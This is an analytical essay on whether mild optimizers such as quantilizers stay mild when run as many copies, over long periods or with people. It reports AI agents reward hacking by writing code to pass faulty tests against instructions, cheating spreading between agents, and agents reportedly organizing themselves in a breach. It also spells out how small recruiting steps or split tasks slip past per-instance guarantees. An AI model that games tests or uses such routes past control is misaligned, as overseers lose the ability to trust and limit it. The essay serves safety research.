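# Capability limits for AI systems that run as many copies, for long periods or with human partners

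## What does it mean to rely on an AI system being too weak to build a stronger one?

In AI safety, a capability limit is a claim that an AI system cannot do some task. Such claims matter most when nothing else guarantees that the system will behave well. One such case is mild optimization, in which a system pursues a goal only to a limited degree, without searching for the most extreme way to satisfy it. The system could undo its own mildness by building another system that pursues the same goal without restraint. This danger seems to go away if the system lacks the skill to do that, but its skill may depend on how many copies of it run, how long they run and which people work with them. A claim that holds for one copy over an afternoon may therefore fail for ten thousand copies over a month.

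In *Mild optimization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the longtime AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer stops once it has painted the car, but a system that optimizes hard has reason to continue because it can never be quite certain of success. The paint might peel, or the camera that showed a pink car might be faulty, so each further check or spare pink car makes success slightly more likely.

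The system that goes on is a maximizer, which picks whatever option scores highest on its objective. This score is usually called utility, and expected utility is the average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer can still take extreme actions when its utility is capped. Suppose the system gets 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Yudkowsky points out that a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance. The maximizer will therefore choose to turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that improves the odds at all. An instruction to keep side effects small has the same problem when the system goes to extremes to eliminate them.

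A satisficer, unlike a maximizer, accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, say 0.95. (Herbert Simon drew this contrast in 1956, arguing that people seldom have the means to find the best option.) A satisficer may paint the car and stop, because that meets the threshold. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets it, however extreme the plan is.

### How "good enough" can lead to a maximizer

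One extreme plan, handing the job to a maximizer, may also be an easy one. Stuart Armstrong described it in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated plan that meets its threshold. A maximizer with the same utility function could carry out that plan or a better one, so handing it the job yields at least as much expected utility and also meets the threshold. If the handover is simple, as it might be for a system able to rewrite itself, it is easier than carrying out a laborious plan.

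BruceyB, a reader of Armstrong's post, gave an example in which the handover is necessary. Sally is a satisficer on a game show, and her threshold is an expected 9 paperclips. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows she would take the 9, because 9 is good enough, so her expected winnings are (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so its expected winnings would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

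Other readers objected that Sally could choose a strategy in advance ("decline the first offer") and leave her code alone. That is right, though in this game a maximizer would do the same. A more damaging objection is that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change anything. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer satisfies the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer may not. The post's title therefore seems too strong.

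The argument shows that a satisficer's rule permits the change, and in cases like Sally's requires it. Where the rule only permits it, the outcome depends on how the system chooses among acceptable plans. A system that takes the first one it finds, or the one that uses the fewest resources, could well choose the handover.

Another reader noted that a satisficer may, instead of modifying itself, build a maximizing "minion" to gather resources, which could keep running after the satisficer has met its target. A successor is any optimizer that a system builds, trains or starts, including a changed version of itself. The successor problem is the possibility that a mild optimizer produces a successor that is not mild.

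In Yudkowsky's terms, satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A way of choosing is reflectively consistent if a system that uses it can approve a successor that chooses the same way, where "approve" means only that the decision rule counts the option as acceptable. It is reflectively stable, by his definition in LessWrong's *reflective stability*, if the system will construct only successors that choose the same way. A satisficer can approve another satisficer, but it can also approve a maximizer. A system that maximizes paperclips is stable with respect to that goal, since a successor that pursued any other goal would make fewer paperclips.

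Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) attributes the asymmetry between maximizers and satisficers to the difference between > and ≥. A maximizer prefers one policy to another when its expected utility is strictly greater, while a satisficer's rule guarantees only that the better policy scores at least as well. Maximizing is therefore compatible with satisficing, but not the reverse. Armstrong tried a design that must keep its expected utility inside a band, which excludes the pure maximizing policy. But a system can land inside the band by mixing an extreme policy with a deliberately useless one, and he conceded that the design is no real improvement.

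Defining "mild" optimization as limited effort does not obviously help, because building a second AI that optimizes harder can take less effort than doing the work directly. Yudkowsky observes that a sufficiently clever human would at some point get lazy and build an AI to do the work, since that takes only a bounded amount of effort. He adds that many smaller steps in a system's reasoning raise the same problem, because taking the highest-ranking solution is about as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. On his account, a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if it does all its thinking with fixed, known algorithms and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. In Arbital's *Other-izing*, he lists as an open problem the search for a rule that is both stable and usable by a system with limited computing power.

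### Quantilizers and the choice of a base distribution

The best-known attempt at such a rule is the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer needs an objective, a fraction q, and a base distribution, which is a range of ordinary behaviour, such as the actions a human might take, each weighted by how likely the human is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the base distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their weights.

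Invented figures for the pink car illustrate the benefit. Suppose that human painters choose an ordinary body-shop job 60% of the time, a spray can 30% and a careful respray with primer 9.99%, and that in the remaining 0.01% of cases they write a program that searches without limit for the surest way to keep the car pink. Suppose also that the program scores highest and the careful respray second. A maximizer writes the program, and a satisficer may do so. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the program and the careful respray, which together make up a tenth of the distribution, so it writes the program with probability 0.0001/0.1, or one in a thousand.

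MIRI presents quantilization as a possible answer to the successor problem. Maximizing is a good way to satisfice but need not be a good way to quantilize, and a quantilizer will tend to avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. Yudkowsky agrees that a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer. But Demski and Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a quantilizer has "no special reason" to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents, and they ask where trusted base distributions would come from.

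These positions are closer than they look, because any protection comes from the dangerous act being rare in the base distribution, and the rule itself does not single out successors. If the painters in the example were machine-learning engineers, who train optimizers for a living, and 5% of them wrote the program, the same quantilizer would write it half the time. An AI system that does technical work would presumably need a base distribution closer to the engineers' than to the painters'.

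### The argument from inability

If the decision rule cannot be trusted to exclude a dangerous successor, lack of skill is a natural thing to fall back on. It has the attraction of not depending on what the system would choose. The argument runs as follows:

1. Building a strong optimizer takes a certain skill, S.
2. This system lacks S.
3. Therefore, this system will not build a strong optimizer.

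The argument depends partly on what counts as "building" and what counts as "strong". Inventing a new learning algorithm takes rare skill, but starting an optimizer that somebody else has written and giving it an objective takes far less. Either would produce a successor, so S has to be the skill that the easiest available route requires. A quantilizer that already ranks its options could become a maximizer through a very small edit to its own code, but the edit would not improve its knowledge or its ability to search. The resulting weak maximizer may be a nuisance without being the strong successor that the argument is meant to exclude.

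The premise that the system lacks S has a different gap. It treats skill as a fixed property and doesn't specify how much time or help the system has. A carpenter who can't build a house in a week might build one in two years, or in a few months with a crew, or might need an electrician for the wiring but manage everything else. Whether the carpenter can build a house therefore depends on the time and help available.

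If an AI system succeeds with a small budget of copies and hours, it can succeed with a larger one, because the extra copies and hours can sit idle. If it fails with a small budget, we can't infer whether it would fail with a larger one unless we assume something about how its ability grows with the budget. So the premise that a system is too weak to build a stronger one may be true under the conditions in which it was tested but false under those in which people use it, and the argument's conclusion is about use.

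### More copies, more time, more people

Three obvious ways to enlarge the budget are to run more copies, run them for longer, or add people who have skills the system lacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew related distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

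More copies correspond to the collective form, and more time corresponds to speed, since a system that runs for ten weeks gets through about as much thinking as one that runs ten times faster for a week. Human partners fit these categories less well, because they make the collective larger but mainly contribute variety. According to the reading-group summary, diversity of knowledge is the one apparent case in which a group does something that a single fast mind might not. Whether these additions can replace quality is contested. Ryan Carey says in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that schemes for imitating human reasoning can basically produce only speed.

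Bostrom's bar for collective superintelligence is far higher than the successor problem requires. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as a system that vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains, whereas a group of AI instances only has to acquire S. Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach is more relevant. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, the tasks that each can do as it stands, but he argues that they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually bring about the others. Building a successor is a use of indirect reach. Bostrom's claim concerns systems that are already superintelligent, so it does not show that a crowd of weak systems could build a stronger one. It does show why a list of tasks that a system fails at directly can understate what the system could bring about.

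A group's ability does not grow in proportion to its size. In the reading-group summary's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one. Using four lists of significant advances, a reader in the same discussion estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists, at a guess, rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Such counts cannot show whether the decline came from badly organized groups or from harder remaining problems. The difference matters because groups can be reorganized, but reorganizing them would not make the remaining problems easier.

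In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that developers who train even a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, will have strong incentives to copy it many times and connect the copies so that they can share what they learn. He expects the group to be more capable than any one copy if the copies cooperate. He compares this with how chimpanzees might see humans, who took over the world as millions of people with an accumulating culture, though no single human was clever enough to do it. Ngo thinks a human with a brain twice the size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together, because the parts of one brain are more tightly integrated, but that a group can reorganize itself far more easily than a brain can rewire itself.

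It is not always clear where one AI ends and the next begins. A reader of Ngo's essay suggested testing this by cutting every cable between two sets of computers and seeing whether each side goes on optimizing by itself. To state a capability limit, it is simpler to count running copies and then identify separately what works together. A model is the trained network, which can run as one copy or ten thousand. An instance is one running copy, with its own context (the text it has in view) and its own tools. An aggregate is everything that works towards one result: all the instances, their running time, their tools and any people who help. A budget sets how much of each the aggregate may use, for example 500 instances for three days, two billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) and ten hours of an engineer's advice.

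The unit of a capability limit is what the limit is claimed to apply to, which could be a model, an instance, a deployment (the model as some organization actually runs it), a group of instances, or a group together with people. "This system lacks S" could refer to any of these, and may be true of some and false of others. If one instance fails for eight hours without help, that is evidence of a limit on one unassisted instance over eight hours. Extending that limit to a company's whole deployment would also require knowing how much the other instances, the extra running time and the company's engineers add.

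## If each instance optimizes only mildly, does the group?

The quantilizer has a numerical guarantee, so we can calculate how much of its mildness remains when many instances run instead of one. For a single choice by a single quantilizer, the guarantee limits how much likelier a dangerous act can become than it is in the base distribution. Running more copies, keeping only the best result and splitting a job into steps all loosen that limit, but at very different rates.

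### The guarantee for one choice

Write γ(a) for the probability of an action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a combined weight of q. Their new probabilities must add up to 1, so the quantilizer multiplies each weight by 1/q. A kept action therefore has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and a rejected one has Q(a) = 0. (An action that only partly fits into the top fraction gets whatever probability is left over, which is less than γ(a)/q.) An event E, such as "the system starts a strong optimizer", is a set of actions, and adding up their probabilities gives

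Q(E) ≤ γ(E)/q.

If people do E once in ten million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 100,000.

The guarantee comes from Jessica Taylor's AAAI workshop paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof. The bound doesn't depend on the objective, so a badly written objective may rank a disaster highest but cannot make it more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The same limit applies to average harm. By MIRI's summary, the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying on its base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

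Taylor also proved that no rule gets more expected utility than a quantilizer under the same limit, which is that no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. A quantilizer achieves the maximum by giving the best actions as much probability as the limit allows and the rest none.

Carey works out one more condition that the limit on average harm needs. He splits the true value of an action into the part the designer wrote down and a hidden part. The guarantee holds if the hidden part can be very bad but only moderately good. If it can also be extremely good, rare hidden benefits may balance rare hidden harms in the base distribution, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while discarding the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. The limit on probabilities, Q(E) ≤ γ(E)/q, holds in both cases, and it is the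 one that matters for the successor problem.

### Running more copies

Suppose an operator runs N quantilizers side by side. The chance that at least one instance does E is no greater than the sum of their individual chances, so it is at most N·γ(E)/q. With γ(E) = 10⁻⁷ and q = 0.01, this limit is 10⁻⁵ for one instance and 0.1 for 10,000. At 100,000 instances the limit reaches 1, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

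This sum does not assume that the instances act independently. If they do, and each is as dangerous as its guarantee allows, the chance that at least one of 10,000 does E is about 9.5%. If they all face the same situation and use the same random numbers, they all make the same choice. The chance that any of them does E is then only one in 100,000, but if one does it, all 10,000 do.

Among 10,000 people, the chance that somebody does E is about one in a thousand. The group of quantilizers is at most 100 times as likely to do it, the same limit that applies to a single quantilizer compared with a single person. But an operator who tested one instance and found a risk of one in 100,000 now has a risk that may be 10,000 times larger. Changing q cannot bring it back down to the tested level, because even at q = 1, where the instances simply imitate people, the group's risk is one in a thousand.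 To get 10,000 instances back to one in 100,000 with q = 0.01, the operator would need a base distribution in which E has a probability of one in 100 billion, which is too small to confirm by watching people.

How much this matters depends on E. If E is a botched paint job, 10,000 instances botch more cars than one does because they paint more cars, but the risk per car stays the same. If E is building a strong successor, one occurrence is enough, so the relevant risk is the chance that any of the 10,000 instances builds one.

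### Keeping the best result

Operators often collect many attempts from their instances, score them with a verifier (a test or judge) and keep the highest-scoring one, a procedure known as best-of-n sampling. This makes the group's optimization less mild because it selects more strongly than each instance already did on its own.

A single quantilizer's choice is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top fraction q, so its average rank is the top q/2. If the same objective is used to pick the best of n such choices, the average rank of the winner is the top q/(n+1). With q = 0.1, that means the top 5% for one instance and the top 0.1% for the best of 99. The winner is one of the n attempts, so the chance that it belongs to E is at most n·γ(E)/q. A single quantilizer with a fraction of q/n (here about 0.001) has the same bound. Picking the best of 99 mild optimizers' choices can therefore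 be as risky as using one much less mild optimizer.

In the pink car example from the previous section, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 wrote the unlimited search program one time in a thousand. That program had the highest score, so best-of-n sampling selects it whenever it appears. The chance that it appears at least once is 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000. As n grows, the group behaves more like a maximizer over everything the base distribution can produce.

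Researchers usually measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new procedure's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. A quantilizer diverges from its base distribution by ln(1/q), and keeping the best of n samples produces a divergence of at most ln n − (n−1)/n. Many papers treated the second expression as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is better. Even if best-of-n sampling always returned 1, the divergence would be only ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n draws hardly ever repeat, which is usually the case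 with long texts or plans.

The divergence is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, though. Taking the best of 10,000 adds only about 8.2 to it, because it is an average and grows with the logarithm of n. But the same selection can make a rare, high-scoring act nearly 10,000 times as likely.

The benefit levels off much sooner. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n draws beats a single draw from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 99% for n = 99 and 99.9% for n = 999. Increasing n from 99 to 999 therefore raises this maximum by less than one percentage point, but multiplies the limit on E by ten.

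This assumes that the verifier measures what the operator wants. When it doesn't, extra draws can make the result worse as well as riskier. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes how raising n with an imperfect reward selects responses that score well while their actual quality declines. It proposes fixing a target distribution in advance and using additional computation to approximate it more closely. A similar precaution works for quantilizers. An operator with 10,000 draws from the base distribution can pick at random among the best 1,000 instead of taking the single best. If the operator always picks from the top tenth, more draws approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 more accurately without making the selection more extreme.

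### Choosing one step at a time

Copies and selection multiply the limit by N or n. Splitting a job into steps can multiply it by 1/q at every step.

Suppose that ten steps, such as renting computers, collecting data and writing a scoring function, are each harmless alone but together produce a strong optimizer. People take each step with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so they take all ten with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose instead that a separate quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each choice. If the objective always ranks the step highest, the step fills the top tenth by itself, so each quantilizer takes its step with certainty and the group takes all ten. Each quantilizer still satisfies its own guarantee, which caps the step's probability at 0.1/0.1 = 1. A single quantilizer with the same q, choosing among complete ten-step plans, would pick this plan with probability at most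 10⁻¹⁰/0.1 = 10⁻⁹.

The arithmetic is the same whether one instance takes the ten steps in turn or ten instances take one each. In general, k separate choices can make a combination up to (1/q)ᵏ times as likely as it is in the base distribution. MIRI's summary mentions the problem briefly, noting that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

This problem arises only for harms that come from combining steps. If each step does its own harm and the harms add up, then each harm is on average at most 1/q times its usual size, and so is the total. A dataset, a rented computer and a scoring function are different, because they do no harm until somebody combines them.

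The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ also depends on people taking the steps independently, which engineers seldom do. Someone who has rented computers and collected data will probably go on to train a model. If everyone who takes the first step also takes the other nine, the whole plan has a base probability of one in ten, and even a quantilizer over complete plans could choose it every time. Quantilizing over complete plans therefore helps only when people rarely take the dangerous combination of steps.

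### One quantilizer for the whole group

The natural fix is to treat the group as a single chooser. The base distribution then covers complete plans, each specifying what every instance does at every step, and one quantilizer picks a plan from the top fraction q. The original guarantee applies again, and E can now be something that only a group can do.

This removes the multiplication over steps but does much less about the number of instances. If each of 10,000 people does E with probability 10⁻⁷, the chance that at least one of them does it is about 0.1%. A joint quantilizer with q = 0.01 may raise that to about 10%, and so may 10,000 separate ones. The joint quantilizer does better when the harm requires several instances to do E. The chance that at least two do can reach about 0.5% with separate quantilizers, but only about 0.005% with a joint one.

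A joint quantilizer is much less useful than separate ones because it makes only one selection for the whole group. Suppose 10,000 instances work on unrelated tasks, each task's options are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the group's score is the sum. With q = 0.01, separate quantilizers average 0.995 per task. A joint quantilizer averages about 0.508, barely above the 0.5 that the base distribution gets without selection, because the sum of so many unrelated tasks differs little from one plan to the next. The loss would be smaller if the instances worked on one product whose quality depended on a few decisions. But an operator who has paid for 10,000 instances will be tempted to go back to quantilizing them separately.

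The computation required is a further obstacle. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers the simplest way to build a quantilizer, which is to train a model to imitate people, draw many samples from it and keep a good one. Getting a sample in the top 1% takes about 100 draws, yet this narrows the options by only about 6.6 bits, where each bit halves them. Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a bigger model for longer. For a joint quantilizer, each of the 100 samples would be a complete plan for the entire group.

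The base distribution is an even harder problem. Jermyn points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution that can be sampled many times without producing a bad output. A model trained on human text might imitate a good person, someone who only believes they are good, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, and drawing more samples makes the stranger characters more likely to appear. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A reader replied that the relevant comparison is with systems that don't imitate anybody, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger worry than the statistical trade-off. That seems right for a single instance, and the worry grows for a group because there are no records of what 10,000 identical people would do if they worked together for a month.

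Carey's experiments indicate how much data even small cases need. He trained neural networks as quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring share of recorded human play in two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. In all three, the score the system could see differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers beat systems trained to maximize the visible score in every task, but their results against plain imitation were weaker. A quantilizer that imitated the top hundredth of attempts (q = 0.01) did much better than plain imitation at controlling a hopping robot, while quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The hopping robot had the most data, with 3,835 recorded attempts, but the top hundredth of those is only 38.

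It is unclear how to train a quantilizer for general work. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls this an open problem. *Quantilization*, a topic page on LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Would a plan-level quantilizer build a maximizer?

Quantilizing whole plans does give a clearer answer to the successor problem. A plan that builds a harmful optimizer is one more event E. Suppose that the quantilizer chooses its entire plan at the start and that such plans have a probability of one in a million in the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the chance that it picks one is at most one in 10,000. The result is the same if it picks each step in turn, using the probabilities that the plan-level rule assigns given the steps so far, but working out those probabilities requires knowing how complete plans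 would rank.

This is weaker than reflective stability in Yudkowsky's sense, because the argument limits only harmful successors, and only to the extent that they are rare in the base distribution.

A quantilizer's safety depends on whether plans that build a powerful optimizer are rare in the top fraction it picks from. On an easy task, that fraction holds many ordinary plans. On a task that people almost never manage, most of the few plans that succeed may be ones that build such an optimizer. If so, they would fill the top of the ranking, and the quantilizer would usually pick one. The guarantee would still hold, but with q small enough to reach these plans, it would allow nearly anything. A base distribution for a large group makes this worse, because only one of 10,000 imitated engineers needs to start the optimizer.

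### Who assembles the group?

A joint quantilizer needs someone who controls the whole group, such as an operator who starts all the instances. The operator knows how many there are, how many results get thrown away and how the work is divided, and so could in principle quantilize the joint plan. In practice, operators commonly keep the best of many attempts and let agents decide one step at a time. This choice is not drawn from any base distribution, so no factor of 1/q limits it.

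The system may also assemble the group itself, by starting copies or asking people for help. The guarantee covers this recruiting because it is one of the system's own actions. It covers what the recruits do afterwards only if the original plan specified it. Otherwise each recruit makes separate choices, and only the weaker limits for copies and steps apply to the group.

An outsider could give each of the ten steps to a different instance, perhaps at different companies, and combine the results without the operator or any instance knowing. Each instance would have made an ordinary choice, but the person combining the results may be optimizing as hard as possible. Nobody could quantilize the joint plan, because nobody controls all the choices. If anyone can download or rent the model, a guarantee about the group would have to cover people the developer has never met.

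A mild optimizer might still recruit helpers, because recruiting can take very little effort. In software that lets a model call other instances, starting one may take a single line of text. But since a mild optimizer aims only for a decent result, it probably won't recruit if it is a satisficer that has already met its threshold, or if it finds recruiting laborious.

How often a quantilizer recruits help depends on how common recruiting is in the base distribution and how much it improves the result. Effort matters only if the objective includes it. If people ask a colleague for help on one task in five, and help improves the result, the top tenth of plans may all involve help. A quantilizer that samples from that tenth would then recruit every time, five times as often as people do.

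The objection is stronger for large numbers of copies. Hardly anybody asks 10,000 colleagues for help, so a quantilizer with a human base distribution would rarely start 10,000 copies at once. But it could still reach that number through small requests. If every instance starts two more, there are over 16,000 after thirteen rounds, and no single instance has done anything unusual. This is the ten-step problem with recruiting as the step, and only a rule that covers the whole chain would catch it. In July 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. According to *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), the OpenAI agents in that breach had organized themselves unprompted, though they were not mild optimizers.

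### When instances see each other's work

The limit N·γ(E)/q depends on a measured value of γ(E), and the easiest way to get one is to observe individuals working alone. If they behave differently in a group, that value is wrong for the group even before it is multiplied by N.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test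 expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in one version of GPT-5.6.

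Some of the team effect came from the instructions rather than from teammates. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who did not read it cheated in 4 of 68. Group size by itself had no measurable effect. With an empty file and no such sentence, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did.

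So the spread depends on what the agents can see. To track the spread in a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When these honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

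Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. They may have copied it because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test. Warnings worked better if they came early. When agents could see one cheater and nothing was labelled accepted, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one honest agent had warned the team and 2 after two warnings. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the file, 82% cheated despite a warning.

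These were ordinary commercial models, and most of the experiments used only one of them, on one type of task with a planted first cheat. The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

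Using human behaviour as a quantilizer's base distribution would not avoid the problem, since psychological research that Vaid cites has found that people also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The guarantee should use the probability of E given everything the instance can see, including what other instances have done. In Vaid's experiments, agents who saw a teammate's cheating accepted cheated about 13 times as often as agents working alone (94% against 7%). An operator who had measured γ(E) on isolated instances would have to raise the limit for each instance by a similar factor before multiplying by the number of instances.

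## What can many copies do that one cannot?

Running more copies makes a rare success likelier for the same reason that it makes a rare accident likelier. Suppose that one instance completes a hard task with probability p, and that N instances attempt it without communicating. If their attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

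If each instance succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a single instance will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% with 1,000 instances and over 99.99% with 10,000. If p = 10⁻⁹, 10,000 instances have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of at least one success, and a 50% chance would require nearly 700 million instances.

A test of ordinary size can't distinguish a success rate of 0.001 per attempt from one of 10⁻⁹. Even at the higher rate, an evaluator who runs the task 100 times will see no successes nine times out of ten. Yet 10,000 copies would almost certainly succeed at the higher rate and fail at the lower one.

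### Finding the success

A success among 1,000 attempts is of little use unless someone can identify it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, and the verifier accepts every success but also wrongly accepts 1% of failures. Then only about one in eleven accepted attempts is a real success.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) had eight instances of a model work separately, then had the same model read all eight attempts and submit one. On questions that require a long search for a fact, this raised the score from 19.3% for a single instance to 35.8%, because a right answer is easy to recognize once an instance has found it. On a set of hard programming tasks, the extra attempts did not help, and the score went from 27.5% to 25.5%.

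Building an optimizer is often the easy kind of task, because a program can run each candidate on test problems and compare the results. Two of the 12 tasks in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) come close to building an optimizer, and a program grades both. In one, agents write a rule that picks which examples to label for a learning system. In the other, they write an algorithm that spreads a large model's work across chips.

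Automatic scoring also has drawbacks. Grading a single entry for the labelling task can take hours because it requires retraining models on several datasets. Selection also favours attempts that exploit a flaw in the scoring, and Wang and colleagues had to exclude such runs from two of their tasks. Still, a group can usually measure whether it has produced a better optimizer, which it cannot do for a persuasive essay.

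### Failing together

The formula also holds only if copies fail independently, but copies of one model have the same weights and tend to fail on the same tasks. Running 10,000 copies doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all.

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which are puzzles whose rules the player has to infer by playing. A single instance attempted each game 64 times. The reported rates imply six complete solutions of one game, one solution each of two others, and none of the remaining 22, an average of 0.5% per attempt. If every attempt at every game had that chance, 64 copies would solve about 27% of the games. The 64 attempts actually solved three games, or 12%. Running more copies would help with the other 22 only where the chance of success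 is above zero.

An average success rate therefore predicts poorly what a large group of copies will do. The same average could come from a model that occasionally succeeds at every task or from one that often succeeds at a few tasks and never at the others. Using different prompts or models can make failures less alike, but only if their blind spots also differ.

### Copies that share their work

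Park and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley mainly asked whether copies do better when they communicate. They put three or five identical agents in one workspace with a shared log but no manager or roles. Each agent had to claim a different approach, post its findings, and keep to its own approach until it saw a clearly better result from a teammate.

Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Teams of three solved 4.6%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents. By the researchers' count, it takes 33 separate agents to match a team of five and 13 to match a team of three.

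The figure of 33 is uncertain because half of the score at which separate agents match the team comes from the two games that a lone agent solved only once each in 64 attempts. If those two attempts had failed, separate agents would have solved only one game in 25, and no number of them would have reached 8%. The improvement on individual games is better established. A single agent solved the game FT09 in 9.4% of attempts, while teams of three solved it in 90% and teams of five solved it every time.

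In another task, agents built on each other's work to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score was the share of the rectangle filled. In the best three-hour run, the first agent saw that its method left gaps and proposed placing each piece where it touched the most neighbours, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to try every orientation of every piece, which raised the score from about 0.80 to over 0.90. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945. Sixty agents working separately used the same total number of agent-hours as the 20 teams, and the best of them reached 0.883. That agent had also tried the contact idea but hadn't made it work as well in the time.

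Four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Working as a team, they got down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four agents working separately reached 3,160. The best human entry known to the researchers was 2,461 bytes. The team's final design combined two lines of work, one of which had already fallen behind and could not have won by itself.

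Communication takes time and moves, so a team with too little of either can do worse than agents working alone. The digit team trailed the separate agents for about the first hour. On two of the puzzle games, Park and colleagues gave each of five teammates only a fifth of the usual number of moves, and the team did worse than one agent with the full number. Poor feedback can also prevent teams from gaining an advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks in which agents can't reliably tell whether a partial solution is an improvement, teams of two did no better than two separate attempts.

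### Many small teams or one large one

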